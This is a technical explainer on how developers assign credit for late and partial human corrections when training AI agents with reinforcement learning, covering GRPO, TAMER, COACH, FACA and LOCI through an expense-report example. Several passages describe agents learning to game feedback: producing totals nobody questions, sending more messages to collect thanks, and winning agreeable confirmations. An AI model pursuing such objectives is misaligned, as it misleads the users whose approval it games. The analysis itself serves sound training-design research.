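# Assigning credit for delayed and partial human corrections in long-horizon agent tasks

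## What a human correction tells an agent, and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a model, now usually a large language model, that works on a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Developers improve agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score often comes from a person's reaction to the work. How well the agent then learns depends a good deal on how the developer interprets that reaction.

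People tend to react late, after the agent has taken many more steps, and to only part of what went wrong. The developer has to decide which earlier steps the reaction should count against, how heavily, and what to conclude about the steps nobody mentioned. Deciding how much each step contributed to a later result is called credit assignment ("credit" includes blame). Reinforcement learning has always had this problem, and long tasks make it worse. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long-running agents and found that a single score for the whole attempt becomes less informative as the number of steps grows, in both training and evaluation.

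### An expense report in 40 steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn receipts into an expense report with monthly totals. The agent takes 40 steps. At step 6 it reads day-first dates as month-first, so it records a receipt from 3 April, marked 03/04, as 4 March. At step 22 it silently drops 12 receipts it cannot read. The rest of its work is competent. After step 40 the user opens only the monthly totals and writes "March is wrong".

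That message is a correction, meaning a signal from a person that the agent's work should have been different. It is true, and it would help a colleague who could ask a follow-up question, but it gives little information for training. It identifies a month, and no step of the agent's work corresponds to a month. Either fault could have made the March total wrong, since misread dates move receipts in and out of March and some of the 12 missing receipts may belong there. April is probably wrong too, given where the 3 April receipt went, but the user did not mention April, and nobody has noticed the missing receipts.

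### Steps, returns and advantages

A step is one action by the agent and the observation that follows it. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one attempt, and a segment is the sequence of steps between two consecutive user messages. The agent here did the whole report in one segment. The agent chooses its actions using a policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The policy gives the probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s_t$, which is roughly the task and everything the agent has seen so far.

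If step $t$ earns a reward $r_t$, the return from step $t$ is the sum of rewards from there to the end,

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With human judgments there is often only one reward, at the end: say 1 if the user accepts the report and 0 if the user rejects it. With $\gamma = 1$, all 40 steps then have the same return. The misreading at step 6 and a perfectly good addition at step 15 look identical.

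The advantage tells them apart. It is the difference between how well things go on average after this particular action and how well they go on average from this state,

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t),$$

with $Q$ the expected return after taking $a_t$ and $V$ the expected return over all the policy's choices. Say that 70% of reports succeed from the state just before step 6, but only 10% of those in which the agent reads the dates month-first. The misreading then has an advantage of $-0.6$. By step 15 the damage is done, the chance of success is 10% whether or not the agent adds correctly, and the addition has an advantage of about zero even though the report fails.

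A policy-gradient method uses these numbers directly. It changes the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. A positive advantage moves the model that way, a negative one moves it the opposite way, and an advantage of zero leaves it alone. So in this kind of training, whatever a developer concludes from "March is wrong" has to reach the model as one number per step.

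### One number for the whole attempt

Nobody knows the true advantages, so training runs on estimates. A common older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict returns. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), raises two objections to this: the second model is typically about as large as the first, and it is hard to make it accurate at every token (a token is a word or word fragment) when the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO does without it. For each task the policy produces a group of $G$ attempts, a reward model or an automatic check scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage is each attempt's standing within its group:

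$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} \quad \text{for every token } t \text{ of attempt } i .$$

The right-hand side does not contain $t$. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, every token in the completion gets the same value. The estimate then goes into a term for each token,

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\big).$$

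Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to $[1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$, which limits how far one update can go. Training averages the terms over each attempt's tokens, then over the group, and maximizes the result minus a penalty for drift from a reference model.

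If the expense report is one of two failures in a group of eight attempts, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each successful attempt gets $+0.58$ and each failed one $-1.73$. The penalty makes every token of the failed report less likely, including the misread dates, the dropped receipts and the 38 steps with nothing wrong in them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, describes the same effect in an example where a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Because of the division by length, each step's share of the penalty is its share of the tokens, leaving clipping aside. A long, correct piece of reasoning at step 30 therefore receives more of the penalty than a short misreading at step 6.

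Giving every step the same credit can still train the model because errors average out over many attempts. Sound steps appear in both successful and failed attempts, so the updates to them roughly cancel, while the misreading appears mostly in failures and is discouraged on balance. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter trajectories. However, according to *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), using a single advantage for all tokens can increase the variance of the gradient. The problem is worse for agents because their trajectories run from 10 to over 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, trajectories averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Averaging also can't help if all eight attempts misread the dates and fail, because every reward then equals the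 mean, the numerator is zero, and the model learns nothing about dates from that group.

A further difficulty, specific to human corrections, is that the user saw only one of the eight reports. Somebody or something must score the other seven, and applying "March is wrong" to all of them would wrongly penalize any attempt that read the dates correctly. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, ran into this problem when they replayed recorded coding sessions with new agents. A recorded message responds to what the recorded agent did, so it stops fitting once the new agent does something else. They used language models to extract what the user wanted and the criteria by which the user accepted or rejected work, and then to simulate the user's replies from that information. When asked for the next reply in a recorded conversation, the simulator scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to what the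 real user wrote. That was better than the other simulators they tried, but still far from matching the real user.

### What each form of correction reveals

Corrections differ in how much they disclose about the place of the fault and about the right course of action.

| Form | Where the fault lies | What should have been done |
|---|---|---|
| Rating ("2 out of 5") | Somewhere in the rated work | Unknown; only how bad the work was |
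| Rejection ("redo this") | Somewhere in the rejected work | Unknown; only that this will not do |
| Comment ("March is wrong") | As much as the words convey, often a symptom in the result | Known if the comment includes an instruction |
| Edit (the user types in the right March total) | A place in the product, not the step that produced it | The right content for that place |
| Takeover (the user re-sorts the receipts, then hands back) | Usually at or before the moment of takeover | An example of acceptable steps from that moment on |
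| Stop (the user halts the agent at step 30) | In what the agent was doing or about to do | Unknown; only that halting seemed better |

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a way to treat all of these as evidence of one kind. The person picks an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of things they could have done. Each option corresponds to a trajectory $\psi(c)$, and the person tends to pick options whose trajectories are better by their own standard $r$:

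$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)} .$$

A larger $\beta$ means the person chooses more reliably. Inverting the formula with Bayes' rule turns a correction into a belief about $r$. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still builds on this approach and treats a correction as a localized comparison between the original trajectory and an improved one. The formula doesn't specify which options the person had or which trajectory each option stands for.

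When a user stops an agent after step 30 of a 40-step task, the user has chosen the first 30 steps followed by standing still over the full trajectory the agent was about to complete. Both options contain the same first 30 steps, so if rewards add up over steps, those steps cancel out. The stop is then evidence that steps 31 to 40, as the user pictured them, would have been worse than standing still. A developer who blames the earlier steps for the stop is also assuming that the user foresaw trouble because of something the agent had already done. That assumption is often reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the stop alone.

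Low ratings also have a hidden reference point, because people reward and punish relative to what they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore read a punishment as a preference for the trajectory the person had expected, which the agent may never have produced. Comments can be taken too literally. A robot that never moves complies with "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Likewise, an agent told that the March total in its report is wrong could comply literally by leaving March out.

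Jeon and colleagues describe a method for handling a correction at one moment of a movement, such as a push on a robot's arm. The method looks for the trajectory closest to the original that passes through the new position, which spreads the effect of the push smoothly over neighboring moments. This credit assignment rule is based on the physics of arms. An expense report has no equivalent, since correcting the March total does not correct April's.

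They also argue that the choice of form is evidence. If someone switches the robot off instead of pushing it or explaining, that suggests switching off was the more fitting intervention. This inference works only to the extent that people choose a form to suit the task, and a user between two meetings may write three words simply because it is quick.

### Delay and partiality

A correction is delayed if it arrives one or more steps after the step that caused the fault. For example, the correction "March is wrong" comes 34 steps after the misreading and 18 after the dropped receipts. A correction is partial if it covers only some steps, some features of the work or some attempts. Either can occur without the other. A user who objects to the date format right after step 6 gives an immediate correction that covers only that step. An auditor who checks every line of the finished report and lists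 both faults gives a delayed correction that covers everything.

Delayed corrections mostly add noise. If the final judgment is complete, the mistake behind the failures will stand out over enough attempts as the thing they have in common. Partial corrections add bias, which does not average out. Suppose the user always checks the monthly totals, never counts receipts, and cannot tell from a total that a few small items are missing. The user will then accept reports that silently omit unreadable receipts about as often as reports that flag them, perhaps more often, because a flag is a nuisance. Even a million such attempts would teach the agent that omission is fine. No method of dividing up the blame can recover an objection that nobody made, so the missing information has to come from a second reviewer, a rule about receipts, or an assumption about what silence means.

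*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, distinguishes feedback a system asks for from feedback people volunteer. Designers know which pieces of work a person considered when the system asked about them, but they don't know how people choose what to volunteer feedback on. An optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down tends to reflect a strong reaction. Metz and colleagues note that the absence of feedback can be read as silent agreement. That would be wrong for the expense report, because the user never opened the list of receipts. Companies such as Cursor, which trains its coding model on live user reactions, have to decide how to interpret missing feedback.

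### Judging results, judging steps, and what gets rewarded

Outcome supervision means training on a judgment of the finished result only. The GRPO formula above is an example.

Process supervision means training on judgments of individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO for it, in which a reward model scores each reasoning step, training normalizes the scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the last. In a 40-step task, a low score for step 22 lowers the advantage of steps 1 to 22 and does not affect steps 23 to 40. This is more precise than giving every step the same credit, but it still penalizes step 21 for step 22's low score. It also requires scoring all 40 steps, and only experiments can show whether the added precision is worth the effort.

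An unintended objective is a goal that training rewards, or that the agent acquires, although the person did not want it. The user wanted an accurate report. Training that penalizes messages like "March is wrong" rewards the absence of such messages, and an agent can achieve that by reading dates correctly or by producing totals that nobody thinks to question. Intended and unintended objectives can be similar, as a score that Kim and colleagues use to compare coding agents shows. They multiply the share of goals met by $(n_{\text{real}}+1)/(n_{\text{sim}}+1)$, where $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ count the real and the simulated user's messages after the opening request. This is sensible for ranking agents, since steering takes effort from users. As a training reward, the same formula would favor anything the agent did that led the user to send fewer messages.

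### How corrections arise in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how often people interrupt its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops, whether because it has finished, needs to ask a question or is interrupted, so a turn is a segment in the sense above. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Newcomers let Claude act without asking permission in roughly 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by users' 750th session. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with newcomers approving actions one by one and experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks off. The change makes credit assignment harder, because a refused permission concerns one action that has not happened yet, whereas an interruption may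 concern anything the agent has done since the turn began.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, a category that combines the agent's mistakes with things the user forgot to mention. In another 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or excessive; in 7%, the user had received enough help to go on alone; in 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally; and in 5%, the requirements had changed. Claude assigned these reasons, and the published list is not exhaustive. If the 32% holds for new and experienced users alike, interruptions that supply context or corrections occur in roughly 1.6% to 2.9% of turns. A training rule that penalized every interruption would sometimes penalize the agent for having given the user enough help.

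Most objections come after the agent has stopped. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, where pushback means a correction, a rejection or a report that something failed. A language model applied these labels after checks against human annotators, and the developers were early adopters. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so many of these objections probably came soon after the fault, but a turn at the 99.9th percentile lasted 55 minutes. Users also made corrections without explaining them. Only 59% of the code the agents wrote survived into what users committed, mainly because users left code out.

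The figures in *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) need more care. The paper analyzes 16,000 sessions, half of them internal logs, and reports that users explicitly signaled errors in 38.7% of sessions with more than one user message. A session counts if any message after the first contains a listed expression, such as "wrong", "fix", "failed" or "try again", or a Chinese equivalent. This method would count "Now fix the login page", which may just be the next job, and miss "the March total should be higher". The paper also reports a rate of 2.0% for sessions with a single user message, which should be zero by this definition.

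It also matters whether pushback is counted per prompt or per session. Multi-turn sessions in their data had a median of 10 user messages. If pushback occurred independently after 46% of prompts, more than 99% of sessions that long would contain some. Pushback surely clusters, and the two populations only partly overlap, but much of the gap between 38.7% and 99% probably comes from the difference between a word list and a judge that reads the whole conversation.

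Lv and colleagues also report that 36.0% of corrections came after tool execution, meaning that the assistant's immediately preceding step contained a tool call or a tool's output. This has little to do with how far back the fault lies. If the agent had ended its 40 steps with a plain message announcing the finished report, "March is wrong" would fall outside the 36.0%, even though the misreading happened 34 steps earlier. Neither they nor Anthropic nor Baumann and colleagues traced corrections back to the steps that caused them, so the typical delay in everyday use is still unknown.

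## Matching a late reaction to the steps just before it

The simplest way to place a correction is to assume that it concerns what the agent just did. Researchers who trained game-playing agents and robots with live feedback started from this assumption because their trainers watched every move and pressed one button for good and another for bad. They still had to decide how far back in time each button press applied.

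### A probability for every possible delay

Knox and Stone, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), presented the TAMER framework (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent learns a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the feedback a person would give for action $a$ in state $s$, and it always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't look ahead, because Knox and Stone assume the person has already considered where the action leads.

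To train $\hat{H}$, the agent needs to know which step each piece of feedback was about. TAMER assumes a probability density $f_{\text{delay}}$ for the time between a step and the reaction to it. If step $i$ ran from $t_i^s$ to $t_i^e$ and the feedback came at time $t^f$, the step's credit is

$$c_i = \int_{t^f - t_i^e}^{\,t^f - t_i^s} f_{\text{delay}}(t)\, dt .$$

This is the probability that the person's delay was the length it would need to be for the feedback to be about step $i$. A step that begins after the feedback gets no credit.

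Knox and Stone suggested a gamma density for the delay, with shape 2.0 and scale 0.28 seconds, which is $f_{\text{delay}}(t) = (t/0.28^2)\,e^{-t/0.28}$. It peaks at 0.28 seconds and has a mean of 0.56 seconds. The chance of a delay longer than $t$ is $(1 + t/0.28)\,e^{-t/0.28}$. Suppose the agent takes a step every half second and the trainer presses the button just as a step ends. That step gets 0.53 of the credit, the one before it 0.34 and the one before that 0.10. Older steps share the remaining 0.03, most of which goes to the most recent of them.

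Developers can apply these weights in two ways, which Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, set side by side. One is to divide the feedback among the steps before any learning happens. A single press of −1 then gives the last four steps target values of −0.53, −0.34, −0.10 and −0.02, and the model learns to predict each step's target. The other is to keep the feedback $h$ whole and compare it with a weighted sum of predictions,

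$$\delta = h - \sum_i c_i\, \hat{H}(s_i, a_i) .$$

Here the −1 does not determine the value of any single step, because many sets of predictions have the right weighted sum. Other reactions narrow the choice. If a harmless action has also appeared in several windows that drew praise, the model can attribute the bad reaction to a neighboring step and none of it to the harmless action. If the feedback is instead divided among the steps, the harmless action keeps its share of the −1, and the model can only average that share with the praise.

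*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network and changed how credit affects training. The loss for each step is $c_i\,[\hat{H}(s_i,a_i) - h]^2$. Training now moves the prediction for every step in the window toward the full −1, and the credit determines only how strongly. With enough repetition, a step that has received no other feedback ends up with a prediction of −1 even if its credit was 0.02. Warnell and colleagues chose this version because they thought people's feedback applies to individual actions more than to a blend of them.

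### When the trainer waits for the result

Warnell and colleagues tested their method on the Atari game Bowling, which runs at about 20 frames a second. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, and six of the nine agents then played better than their trainers. In these sessions they used a uniform density instead of the gamma density, treating every delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely (the paper gives the lower limit as 0.28 in one place). When eight other people trained agents with the gamma density, the agents did worse.

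The likely reason is that trainers waited to see how many pins fell, and by then the throw or spin they were judging was 2 to 4 seconds old. The gamma density gives delays of more than 2 seconds a total probability of 0.6%, so almost all the credit went to frames where the ball was just rolling. The flat density gives those delays a probability of more than half. The comparison was small and covered a single game, but it points to a general weakness in densities fitted to how fast people press buttons, which leave out the time people spend waiting for a consequence they can judge.

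In the expense report, that wait accounts for nearly all of the delay. If the agent works at two steps a second, far faster than most real agents, and the user writes "March is wrong" the instant step 40 ends, the date misreading at step 6 is 17 seconds old, and the gamma density gives that step a credit of about $2 \times 10^{-25}$. If the user takes 10 seconds to open the totals, even step 40 gets only about $10^{-14}$. Rescaling the credits to sum to one makes things worse, because step 40 then gets 82% of the blame for a fault that happened 34 steps earlier.

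If a developer stretches a flat density to cover the whole task, each step's credit is proportional to how long the step took. Credit is then uniform, as in outcome supervision, but over seconds instead of tokens.

At the other extreme, when steps are slow and the person reacts quickly, the density gives nearly all the credit to the step that just ended. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024) had people guide a robot through a grid by saying "yes" and "no". The robot moved once every 1.25 seconds. They later trained a TAMER agent on some of the recordings, using the same gamma density and only the three most recent steps. At that step length, a step that has just ended gets 94% of the credit. In their second study, a person spoke while playing Atari games, and some of the remarks were about what was coming next. TAMER would assign those remarks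 to past steps, since its density allows no negative delays.

Feedback that arrives only a step or two late can be wasted if the learner ignores the delay. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a simulated observer who gave +1 when an agent in a maze moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. In some runs the feedback arrived immediately. In others it arrived zero, one or two steps late, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The paper compared an ordinary reinforcement learner (a deep Q-network, or DQN, which estimates long-run returns) with one that added the feedback to its reward. The feedback helped when it was immediate. When it was delayed, the second learner did about as well as the one without feedback, because 70% of the judgments were credited to a later move than the one they described.

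The paper's own method, DQN-TAMER, keeps two models, one for the environment's reward and one for the observer's feedback, and picks the action with the highest weighted sum of their predictions. The weight on human feedback shrinks over time. The method assumed that feedback was equally likely to arrive zero, one or two steps late. That assumption was wrong, but the method still did best, so a rough delay model can be enough when the true delay is at most two steps. The results come from small grid worlds with a program in place of the person, and they provide no evidence about delays of 34 steps.

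### What the number means

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, does without a delay density. It changes the policy directly and keeps a fading record of recent steps called an eligibility trace. In Poole and Lee's notation, slightly simplified, the agent updates the trace $e$ at every step and the parameters $\theta$ whenever feedback $h$ arrives:

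$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, h\, e .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $d$ is a fixed number of steps that allows for a reaction time of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The decay rate $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, shrinks everything already in the trace, so a step $k$ places further back gets $\lambda^k$ times the weight. COACH keeps several traces with different decay rates, and the trainer or the strength of the feedback determines which one applies.

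With $\lambda = 0.95$ and no shift, "March is wrong" assigns step 6 only 17% of the weight it assigns step 40. That is far better than $10^{-25}$, but step 6 still gets just 1% of the total blame, less than any of the 34 steps after it. No $\lambda$ below 1 changes that order, because the trace records only how long ago each step happened.

How much the trace matters depends on whether the person's number is a reward or an advantage. If it is a reward for the state the agent has just reached, the earlier steps that led there should get part of it, and the trace passes it to them. If it is an advantage, the person has already judged the step by where it leads and compared it with what the agent usually does, so only that step needs the feedback. The trace still passes some of the feedback to earlier steps, which adds noise to their updates but does not bias them. This is because the advantages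 of an agent's later actions average zero under its own policy, whatever it did before, a fact that *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) uses in its proof.

COACH treats feedback as advantage because MacGlashan and colleagues had found that people's feedback depended on how well the agent had been doing. This fits everyday teaching, where a teacher praises a mediocre move from a beginner, stops praising it once it is routine, and criticizes it after the student has learned something better. A reward for that move would stay the same as the student improved.

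Treating such feedback as reward can teach an unintended objective. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that people give more positive than negative feedback, and that this creates what they call "positive circuits" when the agent values future reward highly. For example, if three steps of a loop get +1 each and the fourth gets −1, every lap adds 2 to the total reward. Reaching the goal ends the task and stops the reward, so the agent does best by repeating the loop. TAMER avoids this by ignoring future feedback. The same could happen with an office agent whose user answers every progress message with "great, thanks". If training adds up the thanks as reward, the agent has a reason to send more messages and finish later.

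Shah and colleagues asked which algorithms still learn the right behavior when the type of feedback the trainer will give is unknown. They considered reward, advantage, and what they call policy feedback, which is 1 if the action matches what the trainer would have done and 0 if not. The original COACH should converge properly on advantages. On the other two it converges, but possibly to a worse policy, because it ignores the discount factor $\gamma$. In their example, an agent can go left and earn 4 and then 10, or go right and earn 10 at once. Left is worth $4 + 10\gamma$, so right is better whenever $\gamma$ is below 0.6. COACH behaves as if $\gamma$ were 1, so it always goes left.

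Their corrected version, E-COACH, sets $\lambda = 1$, clears the trace at the start of each attempt and multiplies each update by $\gamma^t$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \gamma^t e\, f_{t+1},$$

where $f_{t+1}$ is the feedback on step $t$. Adding up the updates over an attempt and collecting the terms for each step shows why this works. Step $t$ ends up multiplied by the discounted sum of all feedback from that step on, which for reward feedback is the return $G_t$ from the previous section, times $\gamma^t$. E-COACH is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient method carried out one step at a time. Shah and colleagues prove that it converges for all three kinds of feedback, with the usual proviso that policy-gradient methods may stop at a local optimum. In their 10-by-10 grid world, TAMER did badly on reward feedback, since it chased the largest immediate payment.

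The flaw they found in COACH disappears in a task with no discounting, like the expense report. The proof also assumes that a consistent trainer gives feedback on every step before the next one begins. The proof shows how to interpret a feedback value once the developer knows which step it belongs to, so it doesn't help match a message that arrives after step 40 to the right step.

### Using turns in place of seconds

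An office agent's user may reply after ten seconds or after lunch, and the length of the delay is weak evidence of which step went wrong. But the order of the conversation is still known, and Zhao, Wen and colleagues (August 2026) use it in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*. Their method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), uses each user message to assign credit to the segment just before it.

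In their experiments a language model plays the user. With every message it also writes a private label for what it is doing, which the agent never sees. FACA turns the label into a number $f$:

| The simulated user's move | $f$ |
|---|---|
| Confirms a proposal, closes the conversation because the goal is met, or supplies a fact the agent asked for | +1 |
| Is vague, or produces an invalid label | 0 |
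| Asks for clarification, challenges a solution, or changes the goal | −1 |

FACA then compares like with like. For the $q$-th segment, it takes all the attempts in a GRPO group that got that far and received a valid reaction, and normalizes attempt $k$'s reaction within that set:

$$A^{p}_{k,q} = \frac{f_{k,q} - \mathrm{mean}(f_{\cdot,q})}{\mathrm{std}(f_{\cdot,q})} .$$

If only one attempt reached the segment, or all the reactions were the same, the value is zero. The final advantage for every token the agent wrote in that segment is

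$$A_{k,q} = A^{o}_{k} + \lambda A^{p}_{k,q},$$

where $A^{o}_{k}$ is the usual GRPO advantage from an automatic check of the finished task. Here $\lambda$ is the weight on reactions, 0.5 in the main experiments, and has nothing to do with the decay rate in COACH.

The earlier GRPO example had six successes at $+0.58$ and two failures at $-1.73$. If six users confirm and two challenge after the second segment, the reaction term has the same two values, and halving them gives $+0.29$ and $-0.87$. A confirmed segment in a failed attempt gets $-1.73 + 0.29 = -1.44$, a slightly smaller penalty than it would get without the reaction term. A challenged segment in a successful attempt gets $0.58 - 0.87 = -0.29$, so training discourages it even though the agent recovered and finished the task.

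The reaction term can also provide a training signal when the outcomes provide none. During training, all attempts succeeded or all failed in 39% of the smaller model's groups and 31% of the larger model's, so every outcome advantage in those groups was zero.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with FACA and with an otherwise identical method that used only the outcome. They tested the models on nine domains from the τ-bench family of customer-service benchmarks, in which the agent uses tools and talks to a simulated customer. Averaged over three training runs per method, the 8B model solved 40.57% of tasks with FACA and 34.66% with the outcome-only method. The 14B model solved 52.73% with FACA and 42.51% without it. FACA was ahead in all three pairs of runs at both sizes.

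A single-run comparison with the 8B model shows how much depends on charging the right segment:

| How reactions entered the training | Nine-domain average | Telecom average |
|---|---|---|
| Charged to the segment just before, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 39.37 | 47.37 |
| The same, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 36.78 | 45.61 |
| Not used (outcome only) | 34.70 | 30.26 |
| Shifted by one segment | 33.92 | 29.39 |
| Randomized | 32.66 | 26.32 |
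| Sign reversed | 15.08 | 17.11 |

Shifting every reaction by one segment removed the whole benefit. The shifted run also left some banking tasks unfinished, which counted as failures, but the other runs solved only about 3% of those tasks, so this can explain a few tenths of a point at most. The three full FACA runs had a standard deviation of 1.04 points. The 5.45-point gap between aligned and shifted reactions is much larger than that, while the 0.78-point gap between shifted reactions and none could easily be chance. Scores collapsed when the sign was reversed, which confirms that the labels carried information and that training used it.

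### Why the gains are nearly all in Telecom

Two of the nine domains are versions of the same Telecom task set, in which the agent helps a customer repair a phone connection. The 14B model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6% in one version and from 50.6% to 82.7% in the other. In the other seven domains it gained only 0.4 points on average, and it got worse in two of the three Retail domains. The 8B model gained 2.7 points on average in those seven.

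Zhao and colleagues explain this by what the user can see. A Telecom customer has the phone in hand and, when the agent asks for the network setting, looks and reports "2G only", so the next message often shows directly whether the last segment worked. An airline customer can't see a wrong entry in the booking database and may confirm it.

Both models did their reinforcement learning on Airline and Retail tasks only, so whatever helped in Telecom carried over from there. That account is therefore a good one of when reactions are informative, but it can't be the full explanation. In one Telecom version, a FACA-trained 14B model solved 73 tasks that its outcome-only counterpart failed, and failed 7 that the counterpart solved. In 68 of those 73, the outcome-only model ran out of permitted errors. In the one pair of attempts that Zhao and colleagues print at length, it did so by repeatedly calling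 phone tools that only the customer could operate. The FACA model made the same mistake twice, then asked the customer to operate them. Learning from reactions may have taught the model to hand control back and use the reply, a habit that helps most when some tools can only be operated by the user.

All the users were simulated, in a way that favors the method. The simulator is given the customer's true goal and is told to confirm right proposals and challenge wrong ones. It also labels its response as a confirmation or a challenge. Real users sometimes confirm wrong proposals or challenge right ones, and they don't label their responses. A developer would have to infer the label from the user's words, which Zhao and colleagues leave for future work.

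The paper also lists ways the mapping could reward the wrong thing. An agent can earn +1 for asking for a fact it doesn't need, and −1 for correctly refusing a request if the user then argues. In a repeat of the 8B training, positive reactions rose from 70% of segments in the first third to 83% in the last. Nearly all of the growth was in confirmations, while the share of users supplying requested facts stayed near 36%, so the agent apparently did not learn to ask needless questions to earn reward. It is harder to tell whether the extra confirmations reflect better proposals or more agreeable ones. The check on the finished task limits the damage, since an agent that pleases the user but fails the task still loses on the outcome term. The expense report has no such check, so if the user had simply approved it, the segment containing the 12 dropped receipts would have earned +1.

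For the message the user actually sent, FACA would do better than a delay density, because the 40 steps form one segment that contains both faults. But every token in the segment gets the same reaction advantage, so the step that misread the dates is treated the same as the 38 sound steps. If the user had asked for a chart first and only then noticed the March total, FACA would have assigned the complaint to the segment that drew the chart, because it applies each reaction only to the segment just before it.

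## Finding the earlier mistake behind a rejection

Delay models and FACA use only the time a correction arrives, not what the agent did. A person who knows that the March total is wrong could find the misread dates by reading through the 40 steps of the expense report, without running the task again. Researchers have automated this kind of reading either by calculating which of the agent's earlier assumptions conflict with what the user may have wanted, or by giving a language model the transcript and asking it which step went wrong.

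### Checking assumptions against possible intentions

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) introduced LOCI (Localization Of Corrupted Inferences) for conversations in which an assistant gradually works out what the user wants. LOCI looks for interpretations adopted by the assistant that rule out what the user really wants. It needs a list of possible intentions and a list of the interpretations adopted so far. It treats each interpretation $i$ as a constraint $\tilde{\ell}_i$, where $\tilde{\ell}_i(x)$ is 1 if intention $x$ is compatible with the interpretation and 0 if not.

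Suppose the expense agent adopted three interpretations: dates are month-first (step 6), unreadable receipts can be left out (step 22), and totals include tax (step 30). The first two are wrong. When the user rejects the report, the agent can infer that at least one of the three is wrong, but not which.

LOCI first works out how plausible each intention is after the rejection. The developer sets a reliability $\rho_i$ for each interpretation, meaning the probability that it was right before anyone complained. An intention gets a factor for each interpretation,

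$$L_i(x) = \begin{cases} \rho_i & \text{if } x \text{ is compatible with interpretation } i, \\ (1-\rho_i)\,q_i(x) & \text{if it is not,} \end{cases}$$

where $q_i(x)$ describes how likely that particular mistake would be if the user wanted $x$. The belief in an intention is its prior probability times all its factors, rescaled so that the beliefs sum to one over everything except the rejected proposal:

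$$b(x) \propto p_0(x) \prod_i L_i(x) .$$

For the expense report, suppose the priors are equal and every $q_i$ is 1. Suppose also that the reliability is 0.6 for the date reading (03/04 is ambiguous), 0.8 for leaving receipts out, and 0.95 for including tax.

| What the user may have wanted | Wrong interpretations | Weight | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-first dates, unreadable receipts left out, tax included | Dates | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.304 | 0.587 |
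| Month-first dates, unreadable receipts listed, tax included | Receipts | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.114 | 0.220 |
| Month-first dates, unreadable receipts left out, tax excluded | Tax | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.024 | 0.046 |
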